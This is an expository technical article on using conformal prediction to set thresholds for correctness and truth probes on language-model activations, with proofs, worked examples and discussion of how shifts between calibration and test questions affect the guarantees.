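# Conformal prediction for truth and correctness probes, and what happens when test questions differ from calibration questions

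## Probe scores, thresholds and exchangeable questions

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for how likely an answer is to be correct, or a statement to be true. Researchers build probes because language models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and because computing the score takes almost no extra computation once the model has processed the text. Acting on the score requires a cutoff, so that answers above it are accepted and the rest are withheld or sent to a person. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that compute such a cutoff from labelled questions, with a proved limit on how often some kind of error occurs. The proof assumes that the labelled questions and the questions users ask later are interchangeable in a precise statistical sense. In practice they often differ, and then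 the limit may no longer hold.

### How a probe is built

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a vector of a few thousand numbers, its hidden state. To make a correctness probe, a researcher runs the model on a large set of questions, stores the hidden state at one chosen layer and token for each, and marks each answer right or wrong against a reference. A logistic classifier then learns to predict the marks from the vectors. If *u* is the stored vector, the probe score is

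*s* = σ(*w*·*u* + *b*), with σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Fitting means choosing the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that right answers get scores near 1 and wrong answers get scores near 0. It does not change the language model.

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, follow this recipe for their baseline, except that their score is high for wrong answers. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short reference answers, they used 10,000 questions to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the layer and 17,944 to test it. For Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 36 layers, the best layer was typically the 25th. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference as a substring. This test is crude, and any guarantee based on such labels is a guarantee about string matches.

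The information available to a probe depends on the token at which the hidden state is taken. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the answer. It reflects only the question, yet they could still predict success for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the answer, the hidden state reflects both the question and the answer, and *HARISSA* (2026) reports that probes at this later position separate right from wrong answers better. But the earlier position lets an operator abstain before the model generates an answer.

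### Truth probes and correctness probes

A truth probe instead predicts whether a given statement is true, whoever wrote it. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with one of its wrong options, so none of the answers came from the models under study. They then showed each pair to a model, asked whether the answer was medically correct, and fitted a probe to the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

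Truth probes and correctness probes look alike in code, and some papers don't separate them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses "truthfulness" and "correctness" interchangeably. But the difference matters for calibration. A statement has the same label for every model, while the label of a model's own answer depends on the model. Mishra and colleagues made half of their items wrong by design, whereas the share of wrong items for a correctness probe is its model's error rate. The errors also differ in kind. Experts write exam distractors to be plausible, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how these relate to the mistakes a deployed model makes unprompted. A cutoff computed on exam distractors therefore can't be assumed to work for a model's own answers.

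*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) uses linear probes to predict which answer a model will eventually give, whether or not that answer is correct.

### How well the scores rank answers

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

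Correctness probes mostly score between 0.7 and 0.9. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.75 to 0.89 on TriviaQA across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a mean of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code will pass the tests before the model writes it. Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so some of what a probe picks up may be as simple as the length of the prompt.

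Not every study finds that hidden states predict errors. Ashok and May report that their probes, which use only the hidden states of the input, fail to predict whether a model will get a multiple-choice question wrong. Even when hidden states do predict errors, much of the same information may be available elsewhere. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, got an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 from hidden states on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, but adding hidden states to a strong baseline of text and token probabilities raised AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06. Conformal methods accept a score from any source, so these results don't affect the proofs, but they do bear on whether a probe is worth the effort.

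### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90% correct

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring scores between 0 and 1 preserves their order, so AUROC stays the same, but a score of 0.9 becomes 0.81. At most one of those two numbers can be the actual share of right answers among the questions that scored 0.9 before squaring.

Expected calibration error measures how far scores are from the observed frequencies of right answers. Researchers sort the scores into bins, compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps. By convention, a value under 0.05 is good. Mishra and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.775 on textbook-style statements. The calibration error of the raw scores, averaged over four models and four writing styles, was 0.341. Platt scaling, which refits the scores with a logistic curve on extra labelled examples, reduced it to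 0.135, still well above 0.05. For one model, the cutoff that best separated true from false statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A likely reason for the poor calibration of the raw scores is the small training set. The 400 questions gave 800 training statements, fewer than the number of weights in the probe, and a classifier with more weights than examples can fit its training set almost perfectly and push its scores towards 0 and 1.

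Probes can be well calibrated. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to predict whether a model's forecasts of news events would turn out right. One design reached an AUROC of 0.756 with a calibration error of only 0.044. Another, which weights tokens by a learned attention pattern, ranked forecasts well but was persistently overconfident. On new questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, the first design's calibration error rose to 0.140.

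### Why a threshold picked by eye has no guarantee

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) points out that researchers compare these signals almost entirely by how well they rank answers, while a deployed system applies a threshold, and its operator needs to know how often an accepted answer is wrong. The obvious way to choose the threshold is to lower it step by step on a validation set of labelled questions and keep the lowest value at which the share of wrong answers among those accepted still meets the target. Phillips and colleagues tune their thresholds this way.

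Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and 20 validation answers score above a cutoff whose true error rate is 15%. With probability 0.40, two or fewer of the 20 will be wrong, and the cutoff will appear to meet the target. That probability is for a single cutoff fixed in advance. Trying fifty cutoffs and keeping the lowest one that passes raises the risk, because each cutoff tried is another chance for one to pass by luck.

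More validation data shrinks the problem but doesn't give a bound at any particular size. Phillips and colleagues measure the gap between target and actual error instead of bounding it. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, scores based on the spread of the model's outputs left the error among accepted answers well above strict targets. Adding a correctness probe brought it closer. The gap came more from confident wrong answers, which the spread-based scores could not separate from correct ones, than from sampling luck.

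Ashok and May also search for the lowest threshold at which 90% of the probe's accepted predictions on a validation set are correct. They present this as conformal, but the theorem they cite applies to a different threshold. That threshold is a quantile of nonconformity scores (which measure how badly a candidate label fits an item), with a small correction for calibration set size. The proof depends on both the correction and the choice of quantile.

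### Training, calibration and test questions

Conformal methods for probes split the labelled questions into three sets. They fit the probe on the training questions, then set the threshold using the calibration questions, which play no part in the fitting. The test questions stand in for the questions users will ask and are used to measure how the finished rule performs.

Calibrating on the training questions would invalidate the result, because a probe's scores are sharper on the questions it was fitted to than on new ones. Reusing questions whose labels informed any other choice causes the same problem. Mrykhin and Malykh used their 1,000 validation questions to pick the layer, so those questions could not strictly serve as a calibration set too. Similarly, the AUROC of 0.775 from Mishra and colleagues is slightly inflated because they report the layer that did best on the test items.

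Balaji's split is a good example to follow. Seven open models attempted school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and Balaji used 30% of the problems for training, 40% for calibration and 30% for testing. Each model wrote several solutions to most problems, and two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Balaji therefore puts each problem in only one of the three parts and uses one solution per problem at a time. This left 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, which is small but realistic when each label takes an expert's time.

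### What exchangeable means

Items are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Here, an item is a question with the model's answer and its label, and the condition applies to the calibration items and the test item as one list.

Suppose 1,000 questions, some on geography and some on medicine, are shuffled and split into 500 calibration questions and 500 test questions. Every ordering is equally likely, so the questions are exchangeable, and a given test question is as likely as any calibration question to have the lowest score in the group. Independent draws from one source are also exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. The shuffled questions are not independent, because a question in one set cannot also be in the other.

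If all the geography questions go in the calibration set and all the medical ones in the test set, the questions are no longer exchangeable. Order matters, because swapping one question from each set gives an arrangement that this procedure could never have produced. The threshold may still work if the probe happens to behave alike on both subjects, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Subtler steps can also break exchangeability. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) warns against dropping calibration items that the model got wrong.

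The condition doesn't restrict where the training questions come from. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two datasets and tested them on a third, AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. If the calibration questions came from that third dataset, a conformal limit would still hold, but the rule would accept very few answers. A mismatch between training and test questions therefore makes the rule less useful, but the rule loses its guarantee when the calibration questions don't match the test questions.

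### Two ways the questions can shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of being correct on a given input stays the same. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the condition this way. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a simple case in which later data contain more of the inputs that were already uncertain, so the classifier makes more mistakes overall even though no single input has become harder.

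The relation between input and label can also change, which *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) calls concept shift. Both kinds of shift can happen at once. For a probe, concept shift means the same activations now go with a different chance of being correct. Updating the language model can cause this. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes for properties such as refusals and private data lost accuracy after fine-tuning. Newly trained probes recovered most of that accuracy because the information was still in the activations, along a different direction.

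Whether a shift is covariate shift or a change in the relation between input and correctness depends on what counts as the input. Suppose 80% of answers with a probe score of 0.8 are correct in geography, but only 55% in medicine. If the input is the full text of the question, moving from geography to medicine can be pure covariate shift, because each question is as hard for the model as before. If the input is the probe score alone, the same move changes the relation between input and correctness. Weighting methods correct for covariate shift, so whether they apply depends on the choice of input.

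### Two meanings of coverage

Papers on abstention use "coverage" for the share of items that a system handles by itself. Balaji uses it this way, as do Phillips and colleagues. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of automated content moderators, also uses it for the fraction of items that no human reviews. In conformal prediction, the method returns a label set, which contains the labels (correct, wrong) that it cannot rule out for an answer. Coverage is then the probability that this set contains the true label. Choosing an error level alpha of 0.1 means asking for coverage of at least 90%.

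From here on, "coverage" has only its conformal meaning, and a rule's "acceptance rate" is the share of answers it accepts. A method that returned both labels for every answer would have 100% coverage, but if it accepted an answer only when "wrong" was ruled out, its acceptance rate would be zero.

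## How the coverage proof works for a probe

Split conformal prediction turns a probe score into a label set by comparing it with a single threshold. *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) calls the method inductive conformal prediction and guarantees that the label set misses the true label with probability at most alpha, provided the calibration items and the test item are exchangeable. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) restates this guarantee. The proof is short and uses exchangeability in only one step.

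### From a probe score to a label set

Let *p* be the probe score of an answer. The nonconformity score measures how badly a label fits the answer. It is 1 − *p* for the label "correct" and *p* for the label "wrong", so an answer with *p* = 0.9 has a nonconformity score of 0.1 for "correct" and 0.9 for "wrong". *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) uses the same definition for classifiers in general, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label.

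The method then has three steps.

1. For each of the *n* calibration questions, compute the nonconformity score of the true label. A right answer with *p* = 0.9 contributes 0.1, and a wrong answer with *p* = 0.9 contributes 0.9.
2. Sort these *n* numbers and let the threshold *q* be the *k*-th smallest, where *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new answer, keep every label whose nonconformity score is at most *q*. "Correct" stays in the set if *p* ≥ 1 − *q*, and "wrong" stays if *p* ≤ *q*.

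The system accepts an answer if its label set is {correct}, rejects it if the set is {wrong}, and abstains if the set contains both labels or neither.

With very few calibration questions, *k* can be larger than *n*. The convention is then to set *q* to infinity, so every set contains both labels and the system never accepts anything. At alpha = 0.1, this happens with eight or fewer calibration questions.

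Split conformal prediction is called "split" because it uses separate questions for training and calibration. Full conformal prediction, the original version, uses every labelled question for both, but it has to refit the model for each candidate label of each new item. A probe with two labels therefore needs two refits per answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that the split version is a special case of the full one and inherits its guarantee.

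### Why the set contains the true label

Let *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ be the nonconformity scores of the true labels in the calibration set, and let *r* be the score of the test answer's true label. We can't compute *r* when the answer arrives, because the true label is unknown, but the proof uses only the rank of *r* among the other scores. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

1. The label set contains the true label exactly when *r* ≤ *q*. This is just the rule for keeping labels.
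2. *r* ≤ *q* exactly when *r* is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1 scores. If *r* is below the *k*-th smallest calibration score, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores are smaller than *r*. If it is above, at least *k* are.
3. Because the items are exchangeable, *r* is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. The probability that it is among the *k* smallest is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1).
4. Since *k* is at least (*n* + 1)(1 − alpha), this probability is at least 1 − alpha.

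Only step 3 uses exchangeability. The other steps are counting and arithmetic, and they hold for any list of numbers.

Step 3 requires exchangeable scores, but we assumed only that the items are exchangeable. The scores are exchangeable too because the probe is fixed before calibration starts. The same formula turns every item into a score, so reordering the items only reorders the scores. If the probe were trained on the calibration questions, *r* would tend to rank too high.

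The "+1" in the formula for *k* matters most in small samples. With ten calibration questions and alpha = 0.1, the plain 90% quantile is the ninth smallest score, which gives coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The formula picks the tenth, which gives 10/11, or 91%. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same correction by putting a weight of 1/(*n* + 1) on each calibration score and on infinity, which stands in for the unseen test score. Methods for covariate shift change these weights.

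Without ties, coverage is exactly *k*/(*n* + 1), which exceeds 1 − alpha by less than 1/(*n* + 1). Ties can only raise coverage. For example, if a probe gave every answer a score of 0.5, all nonconformity scores would equal 0.5, every label set would contain both labels, and coverage would be 100%. Vovk describes a version that breaks ties at random and has an error probability of exactly alpha.

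An equivalent way to run the method is as a statistical test of each label. To get a label's p-value, the test counts the calibration scores that are at least as large as the label's nonconformity score, adds one, and divides by *n* + 1. The label stays in the set if its p-value is above alpha. For example, if an answer has *p* = 0.95 and 29 of 999 calibration scores are 0.95 or higher, the p-value for "wrong" is 30/1000, so the method rules out "wrong" at any alpha of 0.03 or more.

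### A worked example with 999 calibration questions

With *n* = 999 and alpha = 0.1, *k* = 1000 × 0.9 = 900, so *q* is the 900th smallest calibration score. If *q* is 0.62, "correct" stays in the set for probe scores of 0.38 or more, and "wrong" stays for probe scores of 0.62 or less. An answer that scores above 0.62 therefore gets {correct}, and the system accepts it. An answer that scores below 0.38 gets {wrong}. For scores from 0.38 to 0.62, both labels stay in the set and the system abstains.

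Suppose a better probe gives *q* = 0.35. The label set then includes "correct" if the probe score is at least 0.65, and "wrong" if it is at most 0.35. An answer that scores 0.5 meets neither condition, so its label set is empty and the system abstains again.

Abstentions are empty sets when *q* is below 0.5 and sets with both labels when *q* is above 0.5. If *q* is below 0.5, at least 900 of the 999 calibration items had a true-label score under 0.5, so a plain cutoff at 0.5 would have classified at least 90% of them correctly. Empty sets therefore appear when the probe is more accurate than the user asked for, and sets with both labels appear when it is less accurate.

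An empty set cannot contain the true label, so it counts as a miss. The probability of a miss is at most alpha, which is 10% here, so empty sets can cause abstention on at most about 10% of questions. This limit is an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate for a particular one may be slightly higher. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so the guarantee doesn't limit how often such sets occur.

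Empty sets can leave a user who tolerates more errors with fewer accepted answers. Raising alpha lowers *q*, and once *q* is below 0.5, the cutoff for acceptance is 1 − *q*, which rises as *q* falls. Filling each empty set with the label that fits better fixes this. Every answer then gets a single label, and the guarantee still holds because adding a label cannot lower coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates make a similar change to avoid empty sets in one of their methods for classifiers with many labels.

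*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a truth probe with three labels (true, false and neither) and takes an empty set to mean that a statement is too unusual to classify. That interpretation doesn't apply to the two-label construction here, where an empty set means only that *p* was close to 0.5. Because *p* does not measure how far an answer's activations are from those in the calibration set, the answer to a very unusual question can score 0.99, and the system will accept it.

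### What the 90% is an average over

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee marginal coverage. The probability is an average over possible calibration sets and possible next questions. Coverage may be lower for the one calibration set an operator has, or for the particular kinds of question the operator cares about.

Once the calibration set is fixed, so is *q*, and the long-run coverage on new questions is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. If the items are independent draws and the scores have no ties, converting each score to its percentile in the population turns the 999 calibration scores into random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the 900th smallest of these, which has a Beta(900, 100) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about 0.0095, so roughly 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 0.88 and 0.92. Slightly under half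 give less than 0.90.

Coverage varies more from one calibration set to another when the sets are smaller. At alpha = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage would be about 0.034 for the smallest of Balaji's calibration sets, which has 67 problems, and 0.023 for the largest, which has 158.

An operator who wants assurance about coverage from a single calibration set, rather than only on average, can use a stricter alpha. With 999 calibration questions, using 0.084 instead of 0.1 leaves a less than 5% chance that coverage falls below 90%, provided the questions are drawn independently. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone is enough to guarantee average coverage, but not to support a claim about a single calibration set.

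Coverage measured in an experiment depends on which test questions were drawn, as well as which calibration questions. A formula from Angelopoulos and Bates gives measured coverage a standard deviation of 0.013 at alpha = 0.1 with 999 calibration and 1,000 test questions. With 100 of each, it is 0.042, so a single run that measures 85% is no evidence that anything went wrong.

Coverage is an average over all questions, so it can differ greatly between groups of questions. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the label sets always contain the true label in the large group and never in the small one, coverage is 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. For a probe, the small group might be medical questions that the language model always answers wrongly, with probe scores high enough that every answer is accepted.

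If the operator can tell which topic a question belongs to, they can compute a separate threshold for each topic from that topic's calibration questions alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this gives coverage of at least 1 − alpha within every topic. It requires more labelling, however. At alpha = 0.1, a topic with fewer than nine calibration questions gets an infinite threshold, and the system abstains on every question in that topic.

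The coverage guarantee can't be extended to each individual question. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider methods that guarantee coverage of 1 − alpha at every input, whatever the population. They prove that if no single input has positive probability, such a method must keep each possible label with probability at least 1 − alpha at every input. With two labels and alpha = 0.1, each label is missing at most 10% of the time, so the system would keep both labels and abstain on at least 80% of questions, however good the probe. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to text questions, because there are finitely many strings of a given length and some must have positive probability. But a calibration set will almost never contain the exact question a user asks, so in practice there is no data from which to set a threshold for that question.

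### What a bad probe costs

The proof does not require the probe to be accurate. Suppose its scores are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to the answers. The nonconformity scores of the true labels are then also spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *q* is about 0.9. Answers that score above 0.9 get {correct}, those below 0.1 get {wrong}, and the remaining 80% get both labels. If half of the language model's answers are right, half of the single-label sets are wrong. These are 10% of all questions, so coverage is 90%, which matches the theorem. Angelopoulos and Bates note that random scores in general produce sets that are valid but useless.

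*Hedging predictions in machine learning* concludes that designers of conformal methods need to worry only about efficiency, meaning small label sets, because validity is proved. For a probe, lower efficiency means more abstention.

A probe can rank answers well and still have that loss. The table compares the random probe with a well-calibrated one, whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal the probability that the answer is correct. The calibrated probe's AUROC is 0.83, within the usual range for correctness probes. The middle row uses the same probe with every score squared, which leaves the ranking and therefore the AUROC unchanged. In all three cases, half of the answers are correct, alpha is 0.1, and the calibration set is large enough to make chance variation negligible.

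| Probe scores | *q* | {correct} | {wrong} | Both labels | Error among single-label sets | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0.68 | 31.6% | 31.6% | 36.8% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Same scores, squared | 0.81 | 10.0% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 18.7% | 5.0% |
| Random | 0.90 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Squaring the probe scores cuts the acceptance rate from 31.6% to 10%, because the method pools the nonconformity scores of right and wrong answers and sets one threshold for both. Squaring lowers every probe score, which raises the nonconformity of right answers, lowers that of wrong answers, and so changes their order in the pool. Poor calibration leaves coverage intact but can make the system accept far fewer answers.

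An operator can't tell from an abstention alone what is wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a raw score of 0.5 may mean that the language model is uncertain or that the probe cannot separate true from false statements. The conformal step does not distinguish between the two cases.

### Errors among single-label sets

More than 10% of accepted answers can be wrong at 90% coverage, as the table shows, though an operator may assume otherwise. Sets with both labels always contain the true one, so they raise coverage, but they don't classify the answer as right or wrong.

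Suppose a share *m* of label sets contain a single label. A single-label set that is wrong is a miss, and misses have a probability of at most alpha, so

P(wrong label | single label) = P(single label and wrong) / *m* ≤ alpha / *m*.

If alpha = 0.1 and 30% of questions get single-label sets, the bound on the error rate for those questions is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The bound is uninformative when 10% or fewer of questions get single-label sets, because it is then at least 100%.

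When only 30% of sets have a single label, about 33% of those labels are wrong whatever probe produced them, so 33% is not a rare worst case. The other 70% of sets must contain both labels, because empty sets can't be that common. Then *q* is at least 0.5, so no set is empty. Every miss is therefore a wrong single label, and without ties the misses make up almost exactly 10% of all questions. In all three rows of the table, the error among single-label sets is 0.1 divided by their share of all sets.

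For accepted answers the guarantee is weaker still, because the misses can fall on either {correct} or {wrong}. The same reasoning bounds the error among accepted answers by alpha divided by the acceptance rate. In the last two rows of the table, alpha and the acceptance rate are both 10%, so the bound is 100%. The actual errors are 5% with the squared scores and 50% with the random ones, and an operator can't tell from the coverage guarantee which to expect. Knowing that requires a rule whose limit applies to wrong answers or to accepted answers directly.

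## Three other limits on accepting wrong answers

Suppose a system accepts every answer whose probe score is above a cutoff. Three probabilities describe how often wrong answers get through.

- The false-acceptance rate is P(accepted | wrong), the probability that the system accepts an answer, given that it is wrong.
- The joint error is P(accepted and wrong), the probability that an answer is both.
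- The error among accepted answers is P(wrong | accepted), the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system accepted it.

The joint error equals the false-acceptance rate times the share of answers that are wrong. It also equals the error among accepted answers times the acceptance rate. The joint error therefore can't exceed the false-acceptance rate or the error among accepted answers, and a 10% limit on one of these three measures can be much stricter than a 10% limit on another.

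This section uses the same example throughout. The calibration set has 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, alpha is 0.1, and no two probe scores are equal.

### False-acceptance rate: calibrate on wrong answers only

The cutoff for limiting the false-acceptance rate is calculated from only the *n*₀ wrong calibration answers. It is the *k*-th smallest of their probe scores, where *k* = ⌈(*n*₀ + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉, and the system accepts answers that score above it. With 300 wrong answers and alpha = 0.1, *k* = ⌈270.9⌉ = 271, which leaves 29 wrong calibration answers above the cutoff.

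The proof applies the rank argument from the coverage proof to wrong answers alone. If a new answer is wrong and exchangeable with the 300 wrong calibration answers, its score is equally likely to have any of 301 ranks. It passes only if its score ranks in the top 30, so the probability that it passes is 30/301, or just under 10%.

This argument doesn't use the right answers, so the limit holds however many there are and however they score. For the same reason, the limit doesn't determine how reliable an accepted answer is. If 420 of the 700 right answers also pass, the system accepts 449 answers in all. The joint error is then about 3%, and the error among accepted answers is 29/449, or about 6.5%. If 70% of answers were wrong instead of 30%, and the same cutoff passed 10% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones, the false-acceptance rate would be unchanged, but about 28% of accepted answers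 would be wrong.

As in split conformal prediction, the cutoff is infinite when there are too few calibration items. Here a finite cutoff needs at least 9 wrong answers at alpha = 0.1 and 99 at alpha = 0.01. The more accurate the model, the more labels it takes to find them. If the model gets 5% of questions wrong, finding 99 wrong answers takes about 2,000 labels.

The figure of 30/301 is an average over calibration sets. If the answers are independent draws, the actual false-acceptance rate is above 10% for about 47% of calibration sets. Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *FactTest*, choose a stricter cutoff that keeps the rate at or below alpha with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user sets δ. Their rule takes the smallest *k* for which

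P(Bin(*n*₀, 1 − alpha) ≥ *k*) ≤ δ,

where Bin(*n*₀, 1 − alpha) is the number of successes in *n*₀ independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − alpha.

To see why this works, let *t* be the score that exactly 10% of all wrong answers exceed. The false-acceptance rate is above 10% only if the cutoff is below *t*, which requires at least *k* of the wrong calibration answers to score below *t*. Each does so with probability 0.9, which gives the binomial probability in the formula.

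In the example, with δ = 0.05, the rule gives *k* = 279. This leaves 21 wrong answers above the cutoff instead of 29, and the average false-acceptance rate falls to 22/301, or 7.3%. The rule also needs a larger minimum sample. A finite cutoff requires (1 − alpha)^*n*₀ ≤ δ, which means at least 29 wrong answers at alpha = 0.1 and 299 at alpha = 0.01.

FactTest can use any score of correctness, including a probe's. The paper tests the method on question-answering benchmarks and proves that it rejects few more right answers than the best possible rule would, provided there are enough wrong calibration answers and the score ranks answers in nearly the same order as their true probability of being correct.

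Nie and colleagues argue that coverage is the wrong target for catching wrong answers. A method that returns a set of candidate answers can reach 100% coverage by including every possible answer. A system that accepted any answer in the set would then accept every wrong one. This objection doesn't apply in the same form to the label sets of the previous section, because the system abstains when it keeps both labels.

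### Joint error: count wrong answers among all answers

For a new answer, let *W* be the number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high. The rule for joint error accepts the new answer if

(1 + *W*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ alpha,

where *n* counts all calibration answers, right and wrong. The false-acceptance rule has the same form with *n*₀ + 1 as the denominator. In the example, dividing by 301 allows *W* to be at most 29, while dividing by 1,001 allows it to be as high as 99.

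In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) call joint error the "marginal deployment risk" and derive this rule as a special case of their method, SCoRE. A direct proof starts by listing the 1,000 calibration answers and the new one together. The rule wrongly accepts the new answer only if it is one of the 100 highest-scoring wrong answers on the list. The new answer is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the probability that it is both wrong and accepted is at most 100/1,001.

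A 10% limit on joint error therefore lets through about a third of wrong answers, 99 out of 300 in the calibration set. To get the same cutoff as the false-acceptance rule, the operator would have to set alpha to 0.03. The minimum sample is again 9 or 99 answers, but here right answers count toward it too. If fewer than 100 of the 1,000 calibration answers were wrong, the rule would accept every answer, because the model's error rate would already be below the limit.

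The coverage guarantee also limits joint error, because every accepted wrong answer counts as a miss. Right answers labelled {wrong} and empty sets are also misses, but the joint-error rule doesn't count them, so it can often accept more answers at the same alpha.

The rule is also an instance of conformal risk control, which *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced as a generalisation of split conformal prediction. Each answer has a loss between 0 and 1 at each possible cutoff, and raising the cutoff must never increase the loss. The method takes the lowest cutoff at which (sum of calibration losses + 1) / (*n* + 1) is at most alpha. The 1 added to the sum is the largest loss the new answer could have. A loss of 1 for each accepted wrong answer gives the joint-error rule, and a loss of 1 for each label set that misses the true label gives split conformal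 prediction.

The proof compares this cutoff with the one the method would give if the new answer's loss were known. The cutoff with the known loss can't be higher, because the true loss is at most 1. It depends on which answers are in the combined list but not on their order, so by exchangeability the new answer's expected loss at that cutoff is the average over the list, which is at most alpha. Raising the cutoff can't increase the loss, so the same bound holds at the cutoff actually used.

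In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) use conformal techniques to bound what they call the hallucination rate. Their loss penalises the model for answering when its response does not match the reference, according to *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024). The hallucination rate is therefore the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, not the share of its answers that are wrong. If the hallucination rate is 5% and the model answers 20% of questions, a quarter of the answers users see are wrong.

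SCoRE also covers errors of degree, such as the distance in meaning between a generated radiology report and an expert's. For each new answer, it computes a non-negative number *E*, called a risk-adjusted e-value, whose product with the unknown loss *L* averages at most 1. The system accepts the answer if *E* ≥ 1/alpha. The loss of an accepted answer is then at most alpha × *L* × *E*, which averages at most alpha.

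### Error among accepted answers in a batch

Raising the cutoff never increases the false-acceptance rate or the joint error, but it can increase the error among accepted answers. If four of the ten highest-scoring answers are wrong, a cutoff that accepts only those ten has an error of 40%, even if a lower cutoff has an error of 6.5%. So conformal risk control doesn't apply to the error among accepted answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can rise with the cutoff, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever alpha the user chose.

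A large share of accepted answers can also be wrong even when coverage is high. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, looked for molecules active against an HIV target in a dataset where only 3% were active. They selected each molecule whose label set contained only "active". About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive at 90% coverage, and more than 35% were still inactive at 99% coverage.

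Their alternative, conformal selection, takes a batch of *m* new items at once. For a probe, it works as follows.

1. For each new answer, compute the p-value (1 + *W*)/(*n* + 1).
2. Sort the *m* p-values and find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most alpha × *k*/*m*.
3. Accept the *k* answers with the smallest p-values. If no *k* qualifies, accept nothing.

Steps 2 and 3 are the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. The p-value is the same number that the joint-error rule compares with alpha. Jin and Candès point out that it differs from an ordinary p-value because, among wrong answers alone, the probability that it falls below alpha can be greater than alpha. In the example, about 33% of wrong answers get a p-value of 0.1 or less.

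An equivalent version takes the lowest cutoff at which

*m*(1 + *W*)/(*n* + 1) ÷ (number of batch answers above the cutoff) ≤ alpha,

where *W* now counts the wrong calibration answers above the cutoff. The numerator estimates how many wrong answers in the batch are above the cutoff, and the denominator needs no labels.

Suppose the batch has 1,000 answers and resembles the calibration set. At the cutoff from the false-acceptance rule, the estimate is about 30/449, or 6.7%, so the procedure can lower the cutoff. If 54 wrong and 500 right calibration answers score above a lower cutoff, along with 554 answers from the batch, the estimate is 9.9%, and the procedure would stop at about that point.

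Conformal selection limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over batches. A batch with no accepted answers counts as zero. Bai and Jin extend this measure to losses between 0 and 1 and call it the selective deployment risk. Their proof again uses risk-adjusted e-values. If the procedure accepts *R* of the *m* answers, each accepted answer must have an e-value *E* of at least *m*/(alpha × *R*), so its loss *L* divided by *R* is at most alpha × *L* × *E*/*m*. Because *L* × *E* averages at most 1, each of the *m* answers adds at most alpha/*m* to the risk on average, and the total risk is at most alpha. For answers that are simply right or wrong, a slightly modified version of their procedure selects the same answers as conformal selection.

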